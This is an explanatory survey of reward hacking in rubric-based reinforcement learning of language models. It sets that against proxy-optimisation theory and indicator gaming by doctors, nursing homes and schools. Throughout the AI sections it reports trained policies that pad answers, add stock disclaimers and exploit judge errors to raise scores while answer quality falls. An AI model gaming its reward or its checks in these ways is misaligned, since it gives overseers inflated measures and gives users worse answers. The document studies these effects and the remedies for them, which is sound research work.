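Writing was the only domain that did not fall under the weighted sum. This may be partly because its rubrics gave no measurable credit for naming an item without analysing it. Such mentions earned 32% as much as substantial but unrequested material in medicine, and 13% as much in dialogue. But they also earned nothing in science, where a criterion might require a full derivation, and science still fell. Both the science and writing rubrics rewarded relevant material that nobody had asked for. The researchers leave open why writing improved, but suggest that its policies may have worked this extra material into the text instead of appending it.

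The falls in dialogue and science are also less clearly harmful. In dialogue, most of the fall came from the criterion about repetition and unhelpful material, and both judges chose the trained policy when comparing whole answers. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy's longer, more complete answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, while the other judge mostly chose the untrained model's. Extra detail that would be dangerous in an emergency may be useful to a reader who wants a thorough survey of a research question.

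Changing only how scores were combined also explained less in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. So some of ProRubric's advantage there came from rewording the criteria.

### Scoring each dimension separately

A rising total can also hide a lack of progress on part of the rubric. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (October 2026), Xia, Xu and Shi sorted the criteria for a chat task into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. As they trained Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum, the total rose while the score for communication style stagnated.

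The dimensions overlap, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Xia and colleagues therefore statistically adjusted each dimension's scores to remove whatever the preceding dimensions could predict. The adjusted scores for communication style and factual reliability both fell. Unadjusted scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight on communication style, also fell steadily. The policy was meeting other criteria by listing redundant or irrelevant material.

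Xia and colleagues attribute this to unequal numbers of criteria. A weighted sum is equivalent to averaging the dimension scores, with each dimension weighted by the total weight of its criteria. A dimension can therefore dominate the reward simply because the rubric has more criteria for it.

Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, compares a policy's answers to the same question one dimension at a time. For each dimension, it subtracts the answers' average score and divides by their standard deviation, so that every dimension has the same spread. It then averages the results with equal weights and standardizes that average too. The method builds on GDPO, which Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2026 for training with several rewards. GDPO also standardizes each reward separately, but it uses the same set of rewards for every question. Rubrics cover different dimensions for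 different questions, so Xia and colleagues average only over the dimensions present.

Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria for content and two for style, and a policy writes three answers. The last two columns show how strongly training encourages each answer. A negative number means that training makes the answer less likely.

| Answer | Content | Style | Total | Weighted sum | Separate scoring |
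|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | +0.93 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 7 | +0.46 | +1.22 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.39 | −1.22 |

The weighted sum favours answer A, which ignores style completely. Separate scoring favours B, which is average on content and best on style.

Xia and colleagues compared the two methods by averaging test scores over steps 400 to 600 of training, when reward hacking usually appears. On Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers, the model scored 61.8 before training, 67.4 after training with the weighted sum and 72.5 after training with separate scoring. Separate scoring also beat the weighted sum by 3.6 points on a test of research questions, 9.0 on graduate-level science and 1.9 on HealthBench. It did better than randomly removing criteria in chat and science, but the two did about equally well in medicine, where the dimensions already had more equal weights.

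The total rubric score rose equally fast under both methods, so slower learning by the policy does not explain the benefit of separate scoring. With separate scoring, the neglected dimensions still declined and answers still grew longer, but both changes were smaller than under the weighted sum.

The standardization was essential. When Xia and colleagues averaged the raw dimension scores with equal weights, the Arena-Hard score fell to 64.8, below the weighted sum. A dimension with one criterion can only score 0 or 1, while scores on a dimension with ten criteria usually vary less. The plain average therefore gave too much influence to dimensions with few criteria or noisy scores.

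Standardizing also has a drawback, because it gives small differences as much weight as large ones. If seven of eight answers meet the only criterion in a dimension, the eighth scores −2.6 on that dimension, whether the criterion concerns a dangerous drug interaction or a missing heading. The method also gives safety and style equal weight, which may not be what the developer wants. Someone has to choose the dimensions, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that different people might divide a rubric differently. Separate scoring also can't protect a quality that the rubric omits.

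We can learn little from the medical result about the problem in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Xia and colleagues tested medical answers on the main HealthBench score, the same coverage score that rose in that study while appropriateness fell. They did not use the physicians' separate criteria, so the answers could have become more or less appropriate even though the score rose by 1.9 points.

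## What strong optimisation does to qualities left off the list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out how far a quality can decline when no metric measures it and an AI system optimises everything else without limit.

In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person can't write down everything that matters, so they give the system a proxy, an objective that covers only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

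If the optimisation settles, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise a listed one.

Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, total value rises at first and later falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

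A slightly different resource limit makes it easier to see how large the harm can get. Suppose total value is the sum of the four attributes, A to D, and 2^A + 2^B + 2^C + 2^D can't exceed 64. Each attribute starts at 3, so total value is 12 and half the resources are unused. The best possible total is 16, with each attribute at 4. The system maximizes the sum of the listed attributes and uses the spare resources before it takes any from the unlisted ones.

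| Attributes in the proxy | Total when spare resources run out | Final total, floor of 0 | Final total, floor of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14.3 | 5.9 | −24.0 |
| Two | 15.2 | 9.9 | −10.0 |
| Three | 15.7 | 13.2 | 3.2 |
| All four | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

With revenue and engagement in the proxy, total value rises from 12 to 15.2 before the system starts to reduce diversity and well-being. Lowering both from 0 to −10 removes 20 units of value and adds only 0.09 to the listed attributes, but the proxy measures only that gain.

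Each added metric improves the outcome in this example. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework, a second reward could further reduce effort on the unrewarded task, but here a single metric is already enough to drive everything else to its floor. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy omits even one attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute makes the final outcome arbitrarily bad. With three of the four attributes in the proxy and a floor of −20, the final total is −6.8.

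The proof's main condition is roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This can hold when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last.

### Assumptions that real systems may break

The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the floors may not be low. He also objects that the condition rules out any view of value on which things can only get so bad, although optimizing a proxy can do harm under those views too.

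He proposes a simpler condition. If some unlisted attribute starts above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state, then optimizing the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were. With a floor of 0, the platform that starts at 12 doesn't meet this condition, because it could reach 13.2 with one attribute at zero, but a platform that started at 14 would.

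Both results concern the long run, without specifying how long that is. If a developer stops training early, total value may still be rising. The model also keeps the resource limit fixed, whereas training can make a policy better at several things at once. And it assumes that the proxy measures the listed attributes exactly, so every gain on the list is real.

### Limiting side effects and changing the list

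Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. The first is to require the system to leave unlisted attributes as they are. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, and the platform would stop at the totals in the table's second column. But this requires building a system that avoids disturbing many attributes that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. This isn't enough alone, because a badly behaved system could wreck an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain on a listed one before the person reacted. The remedy therefore also assumes that the system never wastes resources. The person then lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a little more of the shared resource would add the most value. Small improvements in the proxy are then real improvements, and the person updates the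 list as the sensitivities change. The system must change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

The remedies work best together. If the system holds every unlisted attribute constant and the person always lists the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process reaches the best possible state with only two metrics at a time.

Neth replies that anyone who could do this would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and so would hardly need a proxy. He considers a weaker rule, which is to optimize the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. This only requires knowing whether things are improving, but even that can be hard to judge if the harm is delayed or has other possible causes.

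### Weak and strong judge models

In rubric-based training, the proxy can fail because the rubric omits something or because the judge model wrongly accepts an answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was a weighted sum.

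The main runs in each domain differed only in the judge that supplied the reward. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both domains. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers used it only for evaluation.

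Every 25 training steps, they looked for criteria that the training judge had rejected at the previous check and now accepted. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

For example, if the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 30%.

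| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the weak judge's scores kept rising to the end of training, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, which used different questions and a different judge. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

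Using a larger policy did not prevent the problem. In medicine with the weak judge, the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39%, and their rates rose by about 25 percentage points, though the panel gave their answers higher scores.

The rise in the rate is better evidence of reward hacking than its level. A judge that makes random mistakes will newly credit some criteria wrongly even if the policy hasn't changed. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–28% may be cases in which the strong judge was right and the panel wrong. On the other hand, the rate leaves out cases in which only two of the three panel members reject a criterion.

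Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge made. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving one of two required facts. In 35%, the judge treated something the answer only implied as stated. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was similar for both and barely changed during training. The policy got more credit from the same kinds of mistake, not from new ones.

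### Worse answers under an accurate judge

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the same model before rubric training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when judging without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

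| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Using a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. Quality fell by about 1 point in medicine and 0.3 points in science with the strong judge, compared with about 2.3 and 1.7 points with the weak one.

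The weighting of the rubrics may explain why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%, although they carried almost six times as much weight. A standard disclaimer fits many questions, so adding one was probably among the easiest ways to raise the reward.

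Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As the policy met more of the criteria for what an answer should include, its answers to the same question tended to get longer and contain more claims, including more false ones.

This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not change the mix of criteria and retrain. They also ran each configuration only once. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, reweighting criteria and penalizing needless tests did not restore appropriateness, so a better mix may not be enough.

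How bad the result looks also depends on the instructions given to the judges that saw no rubric. These judges had to count false claims and mark down padding, so a long answer could lose points for correctness even if the same proportion of its claims was true. Meeting more of the criteria for included content had almost no correlation with the proportion of false claims. Even so, a patient may be worse off with five false statements than with two. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and safety did not fall at all.

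These results resemble the theory in that the qualities with little or no weight mostly declined. But safety barely changed in either test, and the qualities that declined still scored far above the bottom of the scale. Conciseness fell most, probably because it conflicts most directly with adding material.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to tell when to stop training that takes little compute. They measured how likely the policy was to write, without the rubric, the same answers it had written with the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four main runs, so it gives a developer some warning that a weak judge is no longer helping. With the strong judge, however, it kept rising to the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Neth's rule of stopping when things get worse therefore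 needs a signal that doesn't depend on the rubric.

### Penalties for known exploits

Developers often respond to an exploit by adding a penalty for it. Whether this works depends on what else the policy could do to raise its reward. Suppose padding an answer earns 3 points, repeating key terms earns 2, and an equally easy real improvement earns 1. A 4-point penalty on padding makes repetition the best choice. If the real improvement had earned 2.5 points, the same penalty would have made it the best choice instead.

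*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a test of a length penalty on a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Answers grew rapidly without the penalty, while the reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew together and the answers were shorter. The penalty worked on the behaviour it targeted, but comparing lengths cannot show whether the model found another exploit.

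*Chart-RVR* (2025) describes a new reward that created an exploit. The researchers wanted longer reasoning about charts, so they rewarded length, and some models padded their output with blank lines or repetition. The researchers then gave half the reward at 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the full reward only above a higher threshold. Text with more than five line breaks in a row earned nothing, but this rule would not catch filler made of ordinary words.

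A heavier penalty doesn't necessarily close such gaps. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers trained policies in simulated rule systems that contained loopholes. They multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20 and left the points for gains unchanged. They concluded that as long as some reward is available within the rules, the search keeps adapting towards loopholes that satisfy the new constraints.

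Penalties work better when the developer can detect hacking in general instead of only one form of it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a flat penalty for each detected hack let real performance recover and keep improving during training. Stronger penalties cut the rate of reward hacking from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training task, and from 14% to 3% on another set. But applying the penalty required knowing either the true reward or whether the policy had hacked. A developer may know this for code with trusted tests, but rarely for medical advice.

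Without such access, a developer can keep looking for new exploits during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) introduces Dynalize, which adds penalties to a reward model's score and updates them as the policy changes. In clinical counselling and creative writing, it allowed longer training and produced better answers than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the discovered exploits did not prevent reward hacking. But Dynalize can't prevent an exploit before the policy has used it, and the experiments covered one task at a time. Its success supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument for revising the proxy, in a setting where nobody could calculate the sensitivities their guarantee requires.

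### Whether multi-part rewards leave less room for exploitation

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that splitting one score into several, judging individual steps and writing criteria into rubrics "systematically narrows the mathematical loopholes" open to a policy. They reason that a single score can give the same reward to very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. A judge that also checks each step can tell these apart. The platform example also supports their argument, since each added attribute raised the final total.

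Mahmoud and colleagues did not compare rubrics with a single score, so their results don't refute this. They do show that the remaining loopholes can make answers worse overall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a direct counterexample to "systematically", since one overall score based on the full list of criteria did better than the sum of separate scores for the same criteria.

Each criterion also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. The medical rubrics had about 26 criteria per question. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of them, or 2.7 per answer, while the strong judge wrongly credited 1.2 per answer. A longer rubric may therefore close one loophole by naming a neglected quality but open another if the judge can't assess the new criterion reliably.

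Wang and colleagues are probably right about criteria that check something the old reward ignored, if the judge can assess them accurately. Their broader claim needs a test in which copies of the same policy are trained on the same questions, some with a single score and others with rubrics of different lengths, and people then compare the answers without seeing any rubric.

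## What happens to work outside the indicator set: doctors, nursing homes and schools

If a longer list of metrics leaves less room for gaming, the work it omits should not decline much. Some public services provide a test of this, because governments rewarded or published many indicators while other records continued to track unrewarded work.

### The Quality and Outcomes Framework

In April 2004, the UK tied up to a quarter of family doctors' income to the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), a list of 146 indicators. *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) describes the QOF as possibly the most elaborate and expensive scheme of its kind in health care. The scheme paid out about £1 billion in 2005–06. An average practice, with four doctors, could earn around £130,000 that year by reaching the maximum on every indicator.

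Practices could earn up to 1,050 points. Of these, 550 were for 76 clinical indicators covering eleven chronic diseases, and most of the rest were for organisation, patient surveys and services such as screening. A typical clinical indicator awarded points according to the share of eligible patients who had received a particular kind of care. For example, practices began to earn points for controlling heart patients' blood pressure once they had done so for 25% of them, and earned the full 19 points at 70%.

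The scheme's designers expected doctors to neglect work it didn't pay for. According to Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, the designers made the list of indicators long partly to prevent this. They also set aside 100 points for "holistic care", which depended on how well a practice did in its third-worst disease area. This milder version of paying by the lowest score discouraged practices from specialising in a few of the listed diseases, but it did nothing for diseases that weren't on the list.

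### Care that earned no points

Doran and colleagues examined the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They started with 428 published indicators of good care and kept 42, of which 23 earned points and 19 did not. They dropped indicators if the medical evidence or the method of recording had changed substantially, because such changes could look like effects of the payments. They also excluded patients from an unrewarded indicator if the patient had another illness for which the practice could earn points for the same activity.

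The researchers had no practices outside the scheme to compare with, so they projected each indicator's trend from 2000–01 to 2002–03 forward and compared the projection with what practices did once the payments began. They left out 2003–04, when practices already knew the targets but couldn't yet be paid for meeting them.

In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded indicators beat their projections, while the unrewarded ones showed no overall change. By the third year, only 14 of the rewarded indicators were still ahead. Seven of the nine unrewarded indicators that concerned measurement, such as checking blood pressure, had fallen behind, and the group was 5.6 percentage points below its projection. Of the other ten unrewarded indicators, which concerned prescribing, four had fallen behind and one was ahead.

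The table shows the share of patients with an up-to-date record for four of the measurement indicators.

| Record | Rewarded? | 2002–03 | 2004–05 | 2006–07 | Projection for 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking status, asthma | Yes | 37.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 67.4% |
| Cholesterol, stroke | Yes | 44.5% | 81.2% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Cholesterol, peripheral arterial disease | No | 30.7% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 63.8% |
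| Weight, osteoarthritis | No | 57.2% | 67.0% | 76.7% | 69.5% |

The two cholesterol rows are the most useful comparison because they concern the same blood test. Practices earned points for testing stroke patients but not patients with narrowed arteries in their legs. In the first year, testing of the second group was slightly above its projection of 46.2%, perhaps because practices had become generally better organised. It then slowed, and by 2006–07 it was about ten percentage points below projection. Testing of stroke patients ended almost exactly on its earlier trend.

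The unrewarded care mostly kept improving, but more slowly than before. Doran and colleagues call this effect small. It took more than a year to appear, so a study that ended after the first year would have found no harm.

Not every unrewarded activity suffered. Practices recorded the weight of osteoarthritis patients more often than the trend predicted. Weighing someone is quick, and practices that began routinely weighing diabetic patients, as the QOF required, may have found it easier to weigh everybody.

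### How much the trend can prove

These results depend on the assumption that the old trends would have continued, but improvement usually slows as the remaining patients become harder to reach. Among heart patients, the share with a recorded blood sugar test rose from 27.5% to 52.6% in the two years before 2002–03, and the projection for 2006–07 was 95.5%. Practices reached 85.9%, which counts as a shortfall, although few people would suspect neglect from that figure alone.

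Such ceilings can't explain the whole shortfall. The projection for cholesterol tests in peripheral arterial disease was only 63.8%, which left plenty of room, and practices still fell well short of it. Doran and colleagues also tested their method by predicting 2002–03 from the first two years of data, and the errors were small. But that prediction was only one year ahead, while the shortfall appeared in a projection four years ahead.

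Alternatively, doctors may have come to see the listed activities as more important for reasons unrelated to money. Doran, Reeves and colleagues (2011), in *A sad fact widely known*, replied that it would be "an extraordinary coincidence" if doctors had changed their priorities just as the payments began. This argument is convincing for the jump in rewarded care, which came in the first year, but less so for the unrewarded care, which fell behind later, when other things could also have changed.

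*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The next table gives the median difference from the earlier trend, in percentage points.

| Type of care | Rewarded, year 1 | Rewarded, year 3 | Never rewarded, year 1 | Never rewarded, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processes | +5.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −4.3 |
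| Treatment and immunisation | +3.8 | +3.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −1.9 |

The figures for care that never earned points all come from Doran and colleagues, so the review does not independently confirm their finding. It does show that simple processes such as taking blood pressure fell behind, while the typical treatment indicator hardly moved. Treatment probably matters more to patients than a missing entry in their notes, but a quarter of the unrewarded treatment indicators were at least 4.4 points behind.

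The review also makes the trade-off look worse, because by the third year the median gain on rewarded care had shrunk to 0.7 points, less than the median loss on unrewarded care. The two figures cover different kinds of care, so one can't simply subtract them. But if the old trends overstated how much care would have improved without the payments, they did so for rewarded care too, and the payments achieved more than this comparison suggests.

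Some of the studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed found benefits outside the indicator set. When practices earned points for recording risk factors or advising smokers in one group of patients, they sometimes did more of the same for groups that earned them nothing. Emergency admissions for conditions covered by the QOF fell by 7.7% by the third year, compared with similar admissions for other conditions. Either better care for the covered conditions or worse care for the others could explain this relative fall.

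### Changes within the same illness

Stephen Campbell and colleagues (2009) looked for neglect in the care of diseases on the list. They reviewed the notes of patients with asthma, diabetes and heart disease at 42 English practices, twice before the scheme began and twice after, and separated rewarded from unrewarded care for the same disease. Between 2005 and 2007, unrewarded care got worse for patients with asthma and heart disease. This is a stronger result than a fall below the trend, which can happen while care is still improving.

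Again there was no comparison group, and two observations before the scheme give only a rough idea of the earlier trend. Ho and colleagues note that overall quality for the three diseases stopped improving after the first year, which Campbell and colleagues attributed to a ceiling effect. That could explain why rewarded care levelled off, but not why unrewarded care fell.

Campbell and colleagues also surveyed patients, who found it slightly harder to see the same doctor each time after 2004. Neither the QOF nor the 48-hour appointment target measured this, and either may have contributed to it. The appointment target may have led patients to take whichever doctor was free.

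### Moving patients out of the count

A practice could also change which patients the indicators covered. The QOF let doctors exclude a patient from an indicator if, for example, the patient was terminally ill, couldn't tolerate the drug or had ignored three invitations to attend. This protected patients from unsuitable treatment, but it also gave practices a way to raise their scores. For each indicator, the score was:

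score = patients who received the care / (patients on the register − patients excluded)

Suppose a practice has 100 heart patients on its register, properly excludes 10 of them and controls the blood pressure of 54. Its score is 54/90, or 60%, which earns 14.8 of the 19 points. If it then excludes 10 more patients whose blood pressure is too high, its score becomes 54/80, or 67.5%, and it earns 17.9 points. At the average price of £124.60 per point in 2005–06, the 10 extra exclusions bring in about £395. To get the same score honestly, the practice would have to control the blood pressure of about seven more patients.

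The practice could instead take the ten patients off its heart disease register. Its score would be the same, but the payment per point depended on the square root of the share of its patients who had the disease. The practice would gain only about £280 and would also be paid less for every other heart disease indicator, so excluding the patients was more profitable.

Both incentives changed once a practice reached the upper threshold, which was 70% on this indicator. Further exclusions then earned it nothing, while a longer register raised the price of each point. Gravelle and colleagues used this change to look for gaming among 916 Scottish practices. They grouped practices by whether they had been above or below each threshold in the first year, then compared their behaviour in the second. They could not group practices by second-year scores, because excluding patients would itself have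 pushed some of them over the threshold.

When a practice had missed the threshold in the first year, it excluded an average of 8.55% of patients in the second. Gravelle and colleagues estimated that the rate would have been 7.25% if the practice had already reached the threshold. By that estimate, about 15% of the exclusions in these cases were gaming. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 10.9%.

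Practices that miss thresholds may have patients who are harder to treat in ways the data didn't capture, so Gravelle and colleagues also compared indicators within the same practice. The effect shrank by about half but remained highly significant. It is hard to see why a practice's patients would be unsuitable for treatment mainly on the indicators where it needed points.

The evidence about registers is weaker. Practices that had been above the thresholds reported 3.5% more patients with the relevant diseases than they would have had they been below them, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant within practices. A longer register may also be a good thing, if doctors earned the extra money by finding people with undiagnosed diabetes. The published version, *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2010), likewise found differences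 in exclusions both between and within practices, but differences in reported disease only between practices.

The data cover practices rather than individual patients, so they don't show whether excluded patients got worse care. A doctor might have excluded someone on paper and treated them as before, and someone excluded from the blood pressure indicator still counted towards others. The data do show that exclusions can change which patients an indicator set covers. With a long list of indicators, fewer diseases are likely to be neglected, but each indicator still involves a decision about which patients to count.

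Practices above the upper thresholds could have treated 11.8% fewer patients in 2005–06 without losing any money. Many doctors evidently provided care because they thought patients needed it, not just for the money. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model depends on this kind of unpaid effort for unrewarded work to get done at all.

### Two readings of the nursing-home report cards

The US government relied on publicity instead of payments when it launched the Nursing Home Quality Initiative in 2002. It published a set of clinical scores for each home on a website, first in six pilot states and then nationwide. Homes had a reason to care about the scores if families used them to choose a home.

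Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes' scores improved on the dimensions of quality published online and deteriorated on the unpublished ones. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so a likely explanation is that staff shifted their attention towards the published dimensions. Demand also became sensitive to the published scores, which suggests that homes had a financial reason to raise them even though no payments were tied to them.

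Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Gregory Kruse (2009) studied the same policy and reached a more favourable conclusion. They looked at short nursing home stays after hospital, using small homes that were exempt from publication as a comparison group. Quality on unpublished measures also improved in homes that scored well on the published ones or improved a lot on them, but it stayed the same or got worse in homes with low scores.

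These findings are compatible because an average decline could hide improvements at the better homes, and the two studies covered different patients and unpublished measures. The short-stay measures may also have been closer to the published ones. For example, a home that gets better at managing pain after surgery will probably also help its patients walk sooner, but the same effort may do little for a long-term resident with dementia.

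Strong and weak homes may have differed because the tasks were complements in some homes and substitutes in others. A home with enough nurses can respond to a bad score by improving its routines, which helps with all its work, but a home that is short of nurses has to take the time from other tasks. Neither study establishes this explanation, and others are possible. For example, good managers may raise published and unpublished quality together, in which case publication did not cause the improvement in the unpublished measures.

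Small homes differ from large ones in ways that could affect how their quality changes over time, which weakens the comparisons. Homes also assess their own residents for the published scores, so part of the improvement may reflect more favourable assessments rather than better care. But that would not explain why the unpublished scores got worse in Lu's study.

### Tested subjects and tested pupils in Chicago

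Researchers can study two kinds of omission in schools, because a test can leave out both subjects and pupils. In 1996, Chicago began holding back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score in reading and maths, and putting schools with very low reading scores on probation. Brian Jacob (2005) compared the results with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. Reading and maths scores rose sharply.

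The city also tested science and social studies but attached no penalties to them. Jacob concluded that teachers had moved effort away from these subjects. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, which could take weak pupils out of the results, much as Scottish doctors excluded patients.

Younger pupils did no better than before on a separate state exam in reading and maths that carried no penalties, so that exam did not confirm part of the gain on the city's test. Jacob's analysis of individual test questions suggested that pupils had learned skills specific to the city's test and had tried harder on it. Adding science to the targets would not have fixed this, because the problem was in subjects already targeted.

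The study's main weakness is that the whole city changed its policy at once. Other cities provide some check on the reading and maths results, but it is harder to know how much science scores would have risen without the reform.

Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach (2010) asked which pupils gained. The federal No Child Left Behind Act judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, when it had begun to count under the new law, with pupils who took it a year earlier and had similar third-grade scores. They made a similar comparison for Chicago's 1996 reform.

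Pupils in the middle of the range gained in both reading and maths, but the lowest-scoring fifth did not, and the evidence for the highest scorers was mixed. Teachers concentrating on pupils near the pass mark would produce this pattern. A school gets no credit for a pupil who improves a lot but still fails, or for one who would have passed anyway.

The two groups came from successive years, so another change between 2001 and 2002 could have contributed, but only if it helped middling pupils and not the weakest. The similar pattern after 1996 makes that less likely. Rewarding two subjects instead of one did not protect the weakest pupils, because both targets used the same kind of threshold and so left out many of the same children.

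### An experiment that found no harm

Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman (2011) ran the best-designed of these studies, in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, and found that work outside the indicator set improved rather than being neglected. They randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on the progress of each teacher's own pupils, 100 to bonuses based on the school's average progress, and 100 to no bonus. The bonuses depended on gains in maths and language and averaged around 3% of a teacher's annual pay.

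After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths than pupils in the comparison schools, and 0.17 higher in language. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, although teachers earned no bonuses for these subjects. The schools were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that the bonus schools were better to begin with.

There are at least two possible explanations for this. Children who read well can learn more from a science textbook, so effort in the rewarded subjects may have helped with the others. Teachers also had time to spare, so they could teach more maths without teaching less science. On a typical day, about a quarter of them were absent, and those who were present did not always teach. The bonus did not reduce absence, but teachers in the bonus schools reported giving more homework and more extra classes.

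The experiment is weaker evidence about schools where teachers are already fully occupied. Its two years may also have been too short to reveal harm, since in the British doctors' scheme it took more than a year to show. The researchers measured only school subjects, so their results would not have shown any loss in play or in care for unhappy children.

### From a pass mark to Progress 8

In England, the government replaced a threshold measure of secondary school performance with a broader score. For years, the main published figure had been the share of pupils who got at least five passes at grade C or better, including English and maths, in the GCSE exams taken at 16. A pupil who moved from a D to a C in maths could raise a school's figure, but one who moved from an F to a D could not, so schools had an obvious reason to concentrate on pupils at the border between C and D.

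In 2016, the government replaced this with Progress 8, which adds up a pupil's grades in eight slots. English and maths count double. Three slots are for academic subjects such as science, history and languages, and the remaining three are open to a wider range of qualifications. The government divides the total by ten and subtracts the average for pupils who had similar results at the end of primary school. A school's score is the average over its pupils, so a score of 0.5 means its pupils did half a grade better per subject than similar pupils elsewhere.

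Under this measure, each step up a grade in 2016, such as from F to E, was worth one point, whether or not it crossed the old pass mark. In 2017, when new exams began to replace the old ones, schools could gain more from a step up by an able pupil than from one by a struggling pupil. On the point scale used that year for old-style exams, a move from G to F earned 0.5 points, a move from D to C earned 1, and a move from C to B earned 1.5.

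It is hard to establish whether teachers spent less time on borderline pupils. Every state school changed measures in the same year and the new exams followed almost immediately, so there is no clean comparison. The old incentive also remains, because the government still publishes the share of pupils who pass both English and maths, and most pupils who fail have to continue studying the subject after 16.

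Schools' use of the open slots is easier to observe. Many entered pupils for the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a qualification in everyday software such as spreadsheets. It counted as much as a GCSE, but schools could teach it in days instead of two years. More than 100,000 pupils took it in 2016, several times as many as before.

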